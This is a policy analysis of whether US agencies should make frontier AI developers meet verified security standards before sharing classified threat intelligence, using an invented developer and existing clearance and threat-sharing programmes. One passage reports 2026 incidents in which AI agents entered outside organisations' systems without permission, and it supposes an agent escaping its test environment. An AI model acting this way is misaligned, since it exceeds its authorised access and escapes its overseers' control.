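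Executive Order 13691 (2015) went further by amending Executive Order 12829 to make it easier to clear companies. The amendment let the Department of Homeland Security determine whether companies in a designated critical-infrastructure protection programme were eligible for classified information. The Federal Register's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) then added the department to the agencies that oversee security under the industrial security programme. Part 117 defines the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program that resulted as the sharing of classified information with individuals and organisations that the Secretary of Homeland Security authorises.

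Section 117.9 makes an exception for companies in this scheme, which have their own provisions in section 117.22. For an AI developer without government business, the scheme is the most promising way to get a company-wide clearance, because the developer would not need a procurement to justify its application. The Secretary would still have to admit the developer, whose place in the nation's critical infrastructure is unsettled. A developer that also operates large cloud services might have an easier case.

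Under the ordinary programme, a contracting office can also request a limited facility clearance for a single "contract, agreement, or circumstance", covering only that office's own classified information. The office must describe a compelling need, explain why the clearance should be limited and formally accept the risk. DCSA ends the clearance when the need ends. An agency could try to use this option for a series of briefings about one campaign against AI laboratories. But the company would still have to meet the other requirements, including those on cleared managers and foreign ownership, so a limited clearance reduces the company's access to information more than it reduces the work of qualifying.

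Emergency disclosure and the Defense Department's threat-sharing agreements with its contractors are further exceptions, each with its own terms.

The United Kingdom has a similar system. A British company needs a Facility Security Clearance, once known as List X status, to hold material marked SECRET or above on its own premises. A government department or an existing contractor must sponsor the company, which has to appoint a board-level contact and a security controller. Officials also consider who owns it. If its employees see the material only on government premises, they generally need just their personal clearances. By contrast, an American contractor needs a facility clearance even if its employees see classified material only elsewhere, unless the agency uses one of the exceptions for individuals.

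### Larkfield's application

Larkfield, the invented developer, is incorporated in Delaware and has its only office in California. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund owns 15 per cent of it and appoints one of its seven directors. Of Larkfield's 600 employees, 250 are not American citizens. The company has no classified contracts. Its head of security and a senior engineer already read Secret reports in a government building. The head of security now wants to keep copies at the office so that her team can check them against the company's records.

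Larkfield cannot submit its own application and has no obvious sponsor. The agency that briefs her is willing to help, but its contracting office isn't buying anything from Larkfield. The office could treat a threat-sharing agreement as the basis for sponsorship, or the Secretary of Homeland Security could admit Larkfield to the critical-infrastructure programme, but neither has a duty to do so.

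Suppose the contracting office agrees. Larkfield passes the tests on incorporation, location and lawful conduct. Its head of security is a citizen with a Secret clearance, so she can become the facility security officer. The chief executive and the insider-threat official are also citizens but have never held clearances. If their cases take the average time, they will wait six and a half months.

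The sovereign fund causes more trouble. It has a board seat but does not control the company, so Larkfield will probably need a security control agreement. The fund must accept limits on what its director can see, and the board must find an outside director whom the government will approve. DCSA may also ask about the fund's other dealings with Larkfield, such as a contract to supply AI services to ministries in the fund's home country. None of this is unusual for a defence contractor with foreign investors, and Larkfield would probably get its clearance. If it raised more money from abroad in the meantime, it would have to report the change and perhaps renegotiate the agreement.

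Larkfield can get a clearance despite its 250 non-citizens, but they ordinarily cannot read the reports. Under the Clinton administration's order, only citizens are ordinarily eligible, though an agency can give a foreign national with special expertise limited access for a particular project. Investigators must be able to check the last ten years of the person's life, and the United States must be able to release the information to that person's country. For contractors, Part 117 also excludes intelligence information from this limited access. If the engineer who runs Larkfield's weight storage is an Indian citizen, he probably cannot see a report explaining how a foreign service plans to break into it. He would have to rely on a tearline or on unexplained instructions from a cleared colleague.

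Larkfield also needs an approved safe and, if it wants the reports in electronic form, an authorised computer. These requirements are easier to meet, since Secret documents don't usually need the kind of secure room that takes a year or more to accredit. Larkfield might not have to buy the computer, because Congress has set up a pilot scheme that lets small contractors use another company's classified systems. But a report on a strategic threat may well come from compartmented intelligence, and the head of security would still have to go to the government building to read it.

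Larkfield has its clearance after perhaps a year. A visiting inspector will check the safe, the classified computer, and the records of who has a clearance and what training they have had. She will also ask how the company would detect a cleared employee misusing classified information. The researchers' laptops can still open the newest model's weights, but she has no reason to examine the laptops because they hold nothing classified.

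The same is true of most of what a thief would want. The programme does not require Larkfield to limit how many people can copy the weights, cap the rate at which data leaves its servers, or vet uncleared researchers. The agreement with the sovereign fund protects classified and export-controlled information, but the Bureau of Industry and Security removed its export control on weights along with the rest of the diffusion rule, so the agreement might not stop the fund's director from asking for a copy of the model.

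The largest developers would find parts of this process easier. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. OpenAI and Google were among them. Such work gives the department a reason to sponsor a company that lacks a clearance, and the company could lose sales if DCSA later invalidated that clearance. The inspections would still cover the classified work but not the systems on which the company trains its models.

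One of the tests in section 117.9 might allow an agency to consider how well a developer protects its model weights. A company must not pose "an unacceptable risk to national security interests", in the agency's judgement, and officials could argue that a developer with badly protected frontier weights does. But the section contains no standard for protecting weights, so Larkfield could not tell in advance whether it had to reach SL3, SL4 or some other level, and DCSA's inspectors would have no agreed way to decide whether it had.

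## Government programmes that give companies threat information on security terms

The facility clearance is meant to let companies do classified work for the government. Other programmes mainly warn companies about hackers, and some share unclassified information with companies that have never dealt with DCSA. The Defense Department's programme for its contractors is closest to what AI developers want, because it covers classified and unclassified threat reports under one standard agreement.

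### The Defense Department's programme for contractors

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity programme is a voluntary programme for US Department of Defense contractors that keep the department's sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, on their own computers. Its rules are in 32 CFR Part 236, *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (eCFR, 2015).

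Members receive threat reports and advice on security. The department's Cyber Crime Center analyses incidents and malicious software that contractors have reported, removes the companies' names and circulates the results. Members can download these reports from a web portal or feed them automatically into their own tools. They can also talk to the centre's analysts and attend quarterly meetings. Members that qualify for classified reports learn more about who is attacking their networks and how.

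To join, a company must own or operate an unclassified computer system that handles the department's sensitive information (a "covered" system). It must sign the framework agreement and name the employees who will deal with the programme, giving their citizenship and any clearances for the government to check. The Department of Defense (2024) estimated that an application takes 20 minutes of staff time.

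Joining used to be harder. When the programme opened in 2012, members had to be cleared contractors that could store classified information, and only about 2,650 companies qualified. The department dropped the storage requirement in 2015 but still required a Secret facility clearance. By 2022 about 12,000 companies were eligible. A rule that took effect in April 2024 removed the clearance requirement for ordinary membership, which raised the estimated number of eligible companies to 80,000. Only about 1,000 companies belonged at the time, and the department expected membership to reach 8,000 in nine years.

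Companies the department was turning away made 45 per cent of the applications in 2022, and demand from them was growing. The department also worried that smaller contractors had less to spend on security and could give attackers access to important information. It responded by sharing threat reports with these companies as well. A company-wide security condition would have excluded many of them until their security improved, even though the department's information would have stayed on their computers.

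One commenter on the draft rule asked whether a company's access could eventually depend on its cybersecurity certification or assessment score. The department replied that all current members were eligible for the information. It added that certification levels and scores were controlled information and that the programme did not have them. Without them, its staff could not have given better-secured companies more access.

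### The terms of the framework agreement

The department shows the framework agreement only to applicants whose eligibility it has verified. But Part 236 sets the main terms, which every agreement must follow.

Most of the terms limit what a member can do with the information. Unless the government authorises otherwise, the member can use it only on covered systems in the United States, or on American systems that provide critical transport and logistics for the armed forces. Within the company, only US citizens with a need to know can see it, and the company must be able to encrypt it when sharing it internally. A member can ask permission to share a report with a foreign employee or use it on an overseas system, but must show that it can protect the information there.

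Members cannot pass the information to another company, even one whose staff hold clearances. The exception is an outside firm that runs the member's security, if the government approves the firm and the firm accepts the same restrictions.

Members also cannot sell the information or incorporate it into their products or services. An AI developer that trained a model on the threat reports and then sold access to the model would probably be in breach.

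The programme encourages members to report suspicious activity but does not require it. Defence contractors have a separate duty to report certain incidents. A contractor that discovers an incident affecting a covered system must tell the department within 72 hours, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and give the department access to equipment needed for forensic analysis. These duties are part of the company's contract with the department, so they apply whether or not it is a member of the programme.

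The government must also guard against unauthorised release of anything that identifies the company or reveals its trade secrets, but it can still pass the information to criminal and counterintelligence investigators and to organisations that the threat may affect. A company can sue a government support contractor that misuses its incident report. A frontier developer would want terms like these before reporting an attempt to steal its model weights.

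Section 236.6 is the hardest part to reconcile with a company-wide security condition. Membership does not oblige a company to use the information or change anything on its systems, and a company that acts on a warning does so at its own risk and expense. Under the programme's rules, a member could learn that hackers were exploiting a flaw in its software, leave the flaw unpatched and keep receiving reports. The section also forbids presenting membership as a government endorsement of the company's systems.

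Either side can limit or end its participation at any time. The company must return or destroy the information, as the government directs, when the agreement ends or the company stops being a defence contractor. The same applies if its facility clearance falls below Secret, even though companies can now join without a clearance. Former members must keep protecting what they learned.

The power to limit participation could be useful in a programme for AI developers, because officials could reduce the threat information a careless company receives without expelling it. Part 236 does not set a security standard for deciding when to limit participation.

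Larkfield, the invented developer, could not join the programme today because it does no work for the Defense Department. If it won a small unclassified contract and kept some controlled technical drawings on a separate server, it would have a covered system and could sign the agreement. Its 250 employees who are not citizens would need special permission to read the reports. Its security team could use a malicious network address from a report to protect the server with the drawings, but would need authorisation to use it on the servers that hold the model weights, because those servers contain no defence information.

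An agreement for AI developers would therefore need to define covered systems differently. It would also need a more practical rule on foreign staff, since some of the people who run a developer's most sensitive systems may not be citizens.

### Extra requirements for classified reports

A member that wants classified reports in electronic form must meet four more requirements:

- a facility clearance at Secret or above
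- approved storage for Secret information
- a communications security account, which the National Security Agency administers and which covers the government's encryption material
- access to the Defense Department's secure voice and data systems

All four are handling conditions. A developer could satisfy every one of them with its weights at SL1 on RAND's scale.

The company must also be a "cleared defense contractor", meaning that the Defense Department has cleared it to bid for a contract or support one of the department's programmes. A developer cleared through the Department of Homeland Security's critical-infrastructure scheme would apparently not qualify. Google and OpenAI would be more likely to qualify, because they have agreements to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks.

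These requirements apply only to electronic delivery. A member without secure equipment could still send a cleared employee to a briefing if officials agreed that the employee met the usual tests for access.

Since 2024 the programme has therefore had two levels of access. A company can start receiving unclassified warnings soon after it applies, then decide whether the classified reports are worth getting a facility clearance for. A programme for AI developers could work the same way.

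### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The Department of Homeland Security used to run Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a programme that let companies benefit from classified information without seeing it. It grew out of a 180-day pilot with defence contractors and became a continuing programme in May 2012. Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in February 2013, supported its expansion to the rest of the country's critical infrastructure. HSToday reported that the department later opened it to all public and private organisations based in the United States.

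The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* (2013) explains how the programme worked. Government analysts selected indicators, which are technical traces of an attack such as a malicious web domain, an email header or a file. They sent these through secure channels to commercial service providers, mostly companies that already carried or managed their customers' network traffic. The providers turned each indicator into a signature, a pattern their equipment could recognise automatically.

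If malicious software on a customer's network tried to contact a known hostile domain, the provider redirected the connection to a safe server. The provider could also scan incoming email and quarantine dangerous messages. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that later ran the programme, added a service that searched network traffic records for signs of an attack. CISA (2021) listed three accredited providers, including AT&T and Lumen.

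Each provider signed a memorandum of agreement with the department and had to accept security requirements that protected the indicators from disclosure. Only people with suitable clearances and training could see the indicators. A provider that left the programme had to return the indicators or dispose of them as the memorandum required.

The customer had a commercial contract with the provider, and the government was not a party. When a signature matched something in the customer's traffic, the provider alerted the customer, within the limits set by the security requirements. With the customer's permission, it could also tell the government the time of the match, the indicator involved and the customer's sector, without naming the customer.

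Larkfield could have bought this service in 2021 without changing its own security. The provider might have stopped a forged email before it reached a researcher, but Larkfield would not necessarily have learned who sent it or what they wanted. The service could not have detected an engineer copying the weights for a foreign government.

The arrangement did spare customers from having to protect classified network addresses in their own monitoring tools, because only the provider's equipment held them.

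CISA shut down the programme in December 2023, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). In the programme's last year, CISA used it to share 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of critical-infrastructure partners. CISA then moved to unclassified sharing because it had decided that the successes of classified indicators did not justify their technology and staff costs. CISA's page on the programme, *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, is now in its online archive. In June 2026, Part 236 still contained an invitation for defence contractors to join the programme.

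CISA's decision was about technical indicators, so it is weaker evidence about strategic intelligence. Enhanced Cybersecurity Services could not have delivered a report on a foreign government's intentions, because a provider's equipment cannot act on one.

### Clearances for people in private companies

Strategic intelligence is easier to share in a briefing. A developer's head of security could qualify for a briefing through the Department of Homeland Security's clearance programme under Executive Order 13549, even if the developer had no facility clearance.

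DHS maintains few security clearances for people in the private sector. It had 1,991 active in 2024 across several information-sharing programmes, including 396 granted that year, according to its Office of Inspector General. CISA officials considered the total sufficient. Clearing ten people at each of six frontier developers would increase it by about 3 per cent.

The head of security has a duty to the government to keep the information secret, even after she changes jobs. She loses access if officials withdraw her eligibility or decide that she no longer needs the information. Her company makes no promise about its own security. The background investigation covers her conduct and connections, so it would not reveal whether, say, 200 of her colleagues could copy the model weights.

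An agency could decline to brief anyone from a developer with poor security, but it would need to assess the company separately to apply that policy consistently.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to encourage exchanges of threat information across the economy. The Act covers threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a technique for blocking an attack. It required the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to issue procedures for sharing both classified and unclassified information. A company's representatives still need appropriate clearances to receive classified information, so they must go through the process described above.

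The Act also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing or receiving indicators, and over some monitoring of networks, provided they follow its rules. A developer could therefore report a malicious address to the government with less fear that a customer would sue over the disclosure. Investors could still try to sue if poor security let someone steal the developer's weights.

CISA's main system for unclassified exchanges is Automated Indicator Sharing, which it created in 2016. The system is free and sends indicators between organisations' computers in real time, without naming the source. A company must accept the terms of use, and can sign a further agreement to join a smaller exchange that CISA runs alongside the public one. Inspectors do not assess how well the company protects the rest of its business.

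Although joining is easy, the number of participants outside the federal government fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The system shared more than 10 million indicators and defensive measures in 2024, but one private company supplied 89 per cent of those in the public collection. A programme with only a few AI developers could depend as heavily on one of them, and lose much of its information if that developer left.

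Title I of the Act, which authorises all this, expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only through temporary extensions. A developer therefore could not count on the Act's protection from lawsuits in an exchange meant to last for years. The lapse did not in itself prevent agencies from sharing information, and CISA said before the deadline that it had no immediate plan to close Automated Indicator Sharing.

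### Wider security as a price of entry

None of these programmes makes a company secure its wider business before it receives threat information. The table shows what each one requires instead.

| Programme | Kind of information | Handling condition | Company-wide condition | Verification | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence programme, unclassified reports | Threat reports, indicators and security advice | Citizens only, limited systems and no outside sharing | None | Officials check eligibility and named contacts | Either side withdraws, or the company stops being a defence contractor; it returns or destroys the information |
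| Defence programme, classified reports sent electronically | The above, with classified context | The above, plus a Secret facility clearance, approved storage and secure communications | None for model weights; the clearance process checks foreign ownership | DCSA reviews the company and inspects its classified work | The above, or the company loses its clearance or approved storage |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (closed in 2023) | Indicators, some classified, applied by a provider | Providers protected the indicators and used cleared staff | None for customers | The department accredited providers | A provider left and returned or disposed of the indicators; customers ended their contracts |
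| Private-sector clearances | Classified briefings and reports, usually up to Secret | The reader's clearance, nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know | None | Officials investigate the person | The person loses eligibility or need-to-know |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Unclassified indicators and defensive measures | Terms of use | None | No security inspection | The participant leaves or CISA closes the service |

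The defence programme comes closest, because its members' contracts already require them to protect the department's sensitive information on covered systems. A company that joins should therefore have some safeguards in place. But contractors have these duties whether or not they join. The duties also cover only systems that hold defence information, and an AI developer's most valuable property may be elsewhere.

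Officials could still use the framework agreement as a starting point for AI developers. Its rules on confidentiality, outside security firms and the return of information would need little change. To add a company-wide condition, officials would have to reverse the term that lets members ignore what they read. They would also need to choose a standard for protecting model weights and let the programme's staff see the results of any assessment.

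The two levels of access could let officials enforce such a condition without leaving a developer uninformed. A developer whose security fell below the standard could lose the classified reports but keep the unclassified warnings. Officials would have to decide which warnings were too important to withhold, especially if a report named the developer as the next target.

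## The case for requiring verified company-wide security first

Three separate arguments support requiring company-wide security before a developer receives classified threat information. If spies have already infiltrated the developer, sharing the information could reveal to them what the government knows. A developer with weak defences may be unable to act on a warning. And a government that does not license AI training has few other ways to press a company to protect its model weights.

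No published proposal appears to set out this condition in full, though several writers have argued for its premises. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that most frontier companies are vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. They recommend that the National Security Agency offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats and that ODNI send more warnings to industry, but they attach no security condition to either. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues that American AI needs protection from hostile states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar argument about unreleased models.

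### What a penetrated developer could give away

A foreign intelligence service that obtains a classified report learns what American intelligence knows about the service, and may be able to work out how. It can then change its methods and cut off the source, which would also deprive other companies of the warnings that the source would have helped provide.

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, according to American officials quoted in The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*. The data included plans for an antiship missile, information about the cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, and an electronic warfare library. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the newspaper that the library could give China a reasonable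 idea of how much the United States knew about Chinese radars. An agency would fear that a stolen threat report could similarly reveal how much the United States knew about an adversary.

The contractor kept all this on an unclassified network, although officials said the collection as a whole would count as classified. A company-wide condition would have covered that network, but so would a handling condition if the Navy had recognised that the combined material was classified and treated it accordingly. The theft is good evidence that sensitive material ends up on companies' ordinary networks, but weaker evidence that handling conditions fail when officials apply them.

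Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives selected makers of security software early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can prepare defences before the flaws become public. In March 2012, attack code appeared that seemed to match details Microsoft had given these partners under a strict nondisclosure agreement, according to Microsoft's *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012). Two months later, Microsoft announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that one partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its agreement and been removed from the programme.

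A larger suspected leak in 2025 remains unproven. Microsoft told its partners about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attackers trying to exploit them on 7 July, according to Satter in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reported that the attackers compromised more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. Microsoft investigated whether the information had leaked from the programme, but in August it would not discuss the status of the inquiry. Beijing denied any involvement in the hacking.

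Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to several Chinese companies. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), the new limits apply in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments. If a partner did pass on the details, it may have done so under a legal duty or at an official's request, without anyone breaking into its network. Auditing the partner's defences would not have revealed that risk, but a check for foreign influence, which the US facility clearance already includes, might have.

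One objection is that protecting the government's secrets justifies only a condition on how developers handle the classified information they receive. If a classified report never leaves a government reading room, the agency need not worry about what researchers keep on their laptops.

A developer has to act on what it reads, and its actions can reveal what it has learned even if no classified page leaves the reading room. Suppose Larkfield's head of security learns that a foreign group controls a certain web domain. With the agency's permission, her team searches six months of network records for the domain and then blocks it. If the group is already inside Larkfield's network, it can watch the search and conclude that someone has identified the domain. A more drastic response, such as suddenly suspending one engineer's access to the weights, could reveal more, because the group would then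 know which of its accomplices to warn.

This answers only part of the objection. The agency could require Larkfield to secure the systems its security team uses but ignore how the company stores its model weights. Strategic information is also less likely to leak this way, since an executive who reads about a state's long-term plans and doubles the security budget reveals little. The need for protection therefore justifies checking some of a developer's own systems before sharing tactical or operational information, but does not by itself justify a standard for model weights.

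### Reasons to doubt developers' security

Classified information shared with developers is more likely to be stolen if their systems are easy to penetrate. War on the Rocks (2025) described the leading AI laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", citing an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI. Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates frontier companies more generously, at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. That is still not enough to stop a capable state, and states are the attackers that classified reports are most likely to be about.

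Bearman does not cite an audit for this estimate, and some of the incidents he lists suggest it may be too high. In March 2026 Anthropic misconfigured a publishing system and revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model it had not yet announced. Later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. Bearman does not report that anyone copied the model's weights in any of these incidents.

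An OpenAI engineer is accused of bugging an executive conference room but has not yet been tried. The company found a recorder behind a television on 30 September, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. He pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. Prosecutors say one of his devices held 540 recordings, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and that he had trade-secret material on his computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

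Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors first called the staffer a danger to national security and pointed to his connections with the Saudi government. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

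Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that OpenAI guards its weights badly. The company found the conference-room device within about two days and identified a suspect itself. It also said it had no sign of improper access to weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

The case does show what a handling condition could miss. The engineer is a permanent resident but not a citizen, so he would not ordinarily have been eligible to read a classified report. But a recorder in that room could have captured executives discussing how to respond to one. UA.News reports that government officials sometimes attended meetings there.

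A recorder can also capture research. Another RAND study points out that a company can keep its weights on secured servers, but its algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A security condition that covered only weights would leave those insights exposed.

Developers have also had trouble controlling their own AI systems. In several incidents in 2026, their AI agents got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Frudd reports in *The Epoch Times* that these breaches led some industry leaders to call for slower development and more oversight. No one stole model weights in these incidents, so they are only indirect evidence about espionage. But a developer that cannot stop an agent from making unauthorised outside connections may also struggle to stop an intruder from sending files out. An agent that escaped its test environment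 might also be able to read the security team's notes about a threat, though not documents locked in a safe.

### Warnings that a developer cannot use

Suppose an agency tells Larkfield that a foreign group has bought a researcher's password and plans to copy the newest model. Within hours, the head of security needs to find out which machines hold the weights and who has opened them recently, and then cut off access. But some researchers keep copies on their laptops, and nobody has a list of those copies. By the time she finds them all, the group may have stolen the weights, and the agency would have put a source at risk for very little benefit.

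If Larkfield kept all its weights on central servers and monitored every use, she could check the records that afternoon. SL2 and SL3 include such measures, so company-wide security would make the warning more useful.

Developers need to fix software flaws faster than they used to. Bearman writes that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A developer that takes a week to install an urgent update would gain little from a warning that arrived a day early.

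The company also needs enough people to read the warnings. In 2022 Anthropic's security team had two part-time employees, according to a talk by one of them, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Anthropic is much larger now, but a new developer could start out in the same position. Mitch and colleagues warn that a security team with more information than it can process may miss the items that would have helped it stop an attack.

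The government is partly at fault. The people Mitch and colleagues interviewed complained that official information was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that they had to deal with too many agencies. Making developers meet a security condition would not fix these problems.

The usefulness argument also supports a fairly modest test. An agency could ask whether a developer records access to its weights, has security staff on call and can change its systems quickly. A developer might pass without coming close to SL4. Acting on some warnings takes even less preparation. If an agency names an employee who is working for a foreign service, one manager can suspend that person's access.

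### Access as a benefit to grant and withdraw

The incentive argument applies most directly to model weights. An agency that wants developers to protect their weights better but cannot order them to needs to control something they want, and classified threat information is one candidate. Mitch and colleagues note that Anthropic has asked for faster security clearances and for "systematic collaboration" between frontier developers and intelligence agencies.

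Some security regimes use both rewards and penalties to make investing in security worthwhile, and can withdraw a benefit from a company that falls short. An agency could do the same with threat information. It would publish a standard, have someone check each developer against it, and give those that passed access to classified reports. Later checks would decide whether they kept that access. The reports would have to be regular, so that a developer that fell short had future briefings to lose. The agency could also withdraw only some of the reports, much as Microsoft stopped sending sample attack code to some partners in 2025 but kept them in its programme.

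The condition might benefit the government even when a developer failed to meet it, because officials would have to find out how the company protected its models, including those it used only internally. Rosen and Covino want the government to have more insight into this protection because internal models are often more capable than released ones. Bearman argues that developers should strengthen security around internal models first, since some have no safety restrictions and others have access to the systems that train new models.

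In August 2026 the White House was discussing a voluntary framework for testing models' cyber capabilities using classified standards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If officials showed those standards only to developers that met the security condition, developers would have another reason to qualify.

How much any of this would change a developer's behaviour depends on how much the developer values the information. Mitch and colleagues warn that companies may stay out of a voluntary scheme if its requirements are too strict. If the agency required SL5, it might have nobody to brief, because RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach that level. If Bearman's estimate is right, the leading developers would have to add little to their existing security to meet an SL3 requirement.

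That makes SL4 the most plausible target. Bearman reports that Anthropic has already adopted one SL4 measure, allowing only approved software to run. It has also limited how fast data can leave its network, although SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limit. Anthropic has published a plan for improving its security over roughly the next year. For a developer in this position, the condition would mainly add a deadline and an outside check to work it already intended to do.

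## The case for sharing quickly with willing developers

A developer might need years to reach SL4, and foreign spies would target it before then. An agency could instead immediately share what it knows with any willing developer that can protect the information. The agency would still require clearances, nondisclosure agreements and secure rooms, but would not ask how the developer protects the rest of its business.

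Hersman, Rosen and Covino, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all recommend sharing on roughly these terms. None of them discusses a company-wide condition, but their reasons for sharing are also reasons to doubt one.

### Warning the worst-protected companies

CSET wrote in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models. It expected a full defence to take a long time, because a developer has to protect its weights while many people it does not trust are using the model. Even giving developers the option of securing some weights against state hackers could take years. But agencies can already share threat intelligence and what they have learned from running their own secure facilities. A company-wide security condition would delay this help until the developer had finished its defences.

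The condition would also favour the developers that need help least. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but one is at SL3 on RAND's security scale and the other is at SL1. An agency that required SL3 would warn only the first about a hacking campaign, although hackers who wanted such a model would probably target the second. The Defense Department opened its own threat-sharing programme to uncleared companies in 2024, partly because of a similar worry about small contractors.

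A badly run developer may be unable to use some warnings, but almost any company can reset a stolen password or block a web domain within the hour. An agency could match what it sends to a developer's abilities instead of withholding everything.

### What developers can tell the government

Agencies also want information from developers. CSET gives the example of Microsoft and OpenAI, which work together to monitor attackers. Hersman would have developers report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and signs of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. Intruders are more likely to get into a badly protected developer, so an agency that excluded such companies could miss some of the best evidence about how intruders work.

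A developer that reports a break-in exposes its own weaknesses. If the agency then stopped briefing it, other developers would have a reason to keep quiet about their own break-ins. Hersman wants firewalls to prevent the government from using shared information to punish companies, and legal protection for those that take part in good faith. Withdrawing access because a developer reported a break-in might well count as punishment under such a rule. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, described a similar approach in GovCIO Media's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*. She said Australia had worked on legislation to restrict the use of companies' information to security purposes, and had tried to tell companies how useful their reports were.

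Developers sometimes volunteer sensitive findings. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced a method that quantum computers could use against encryption designed to resist them. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged agencies to strengthen their defences and cited discoveries by frontier AI companies, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The threat is still largely hypothetical. The government apparently got the information without first checking how well the developers protected their weights. CBS News also pointed out that hackers might steal such discoveries from the companies that make them, which is an argument for better security at those companies.

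### What developers and researchers have asked for

In March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI sent the Trump administration proposals for its AI Action Plan. Between them, they asked for faster clearances for people in the industry and classified channels for threat intelligence. CSET quotes AI companies asking the President to confront industrial espionage and "streamline industry engagement with national security departments and agencies". Google's *AI and the future of national security* also called for industry and government to work together. These requests show that developers want the information. They are weak evidence that conditions would do harm, since any company would prefer to get something useful without undergoing inspections and buying new equipment.

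The administration published the Action Plan that July. According to PubKGroup's *Trump AI Plan Calls for Cybersecurity Assessments, Threat Info-Sharing*, the administration planned to expand information-sharing with the private sector, along with evaluations of cyber risk and security guidance. The plan also called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies and agencies would exchange warnings about attacks. CSET notes that a bipartisan group of senators had raised the same idea in 2024.

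Rosen and Covino treat developers' weak security as a reason to help them. They would have ODNI send its warnings through channels at several levels of classification so that industry can receive them, and would extend the NSA's help to the data centres that hold developers' weights. They also suggest a reserve of experts already vetted and cleared by the government, which could ease the shortage of people able to read classified reports.

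Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center is the most detailed proposal. Government and company analysts would work together there on classified reports, with their own secure rooms and computers. She would start with biological threats, because companies and agencies already have better channels for discussing hacking. A board drawn from companies and government would help run the centre, which would take no part in spying abroad or law enforcement at home.

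She expects clearances to remain slow and mostly unavailable to foreign staff, so a small core of cleared experts would do much of the work. Officials could also arrange a one-time read-on, which lets someone outside that core see a particular secret. Most employees would depend on tearlines, or wait until a report was old enough for the government to lower its classification.

Hersman's handling conditions are strict. She considers it inappropriate to spread sensitive information widely inside AI companies, and she wants nondisclosure and information-security agreements in place before the centre opens. She would also check developers' models, and the filters that detect dangerous requests, for ways an adversary could manipulate them. These checks go a little beyond protecting the shared reports, but she does not ask developers to meet a standard for protecting model weights.

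Her proposal is mainly about misuse. A developer that knows how a foreign weapons programme is trying to use its model can design better filters, even if its weights are poorly protected. But the filters don't help if someone steals the weights.

Hersman also thinks trust is too low for a more demanding approach. On 12 June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a method of bypassing their safeguards that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman describes the government's conduct as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. A developer that agreed might see a government security assessment as another means of pressure and decline to take part.

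### Memorandum 11

President Trump adopted much of this approach in June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers.

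The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and digital security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive

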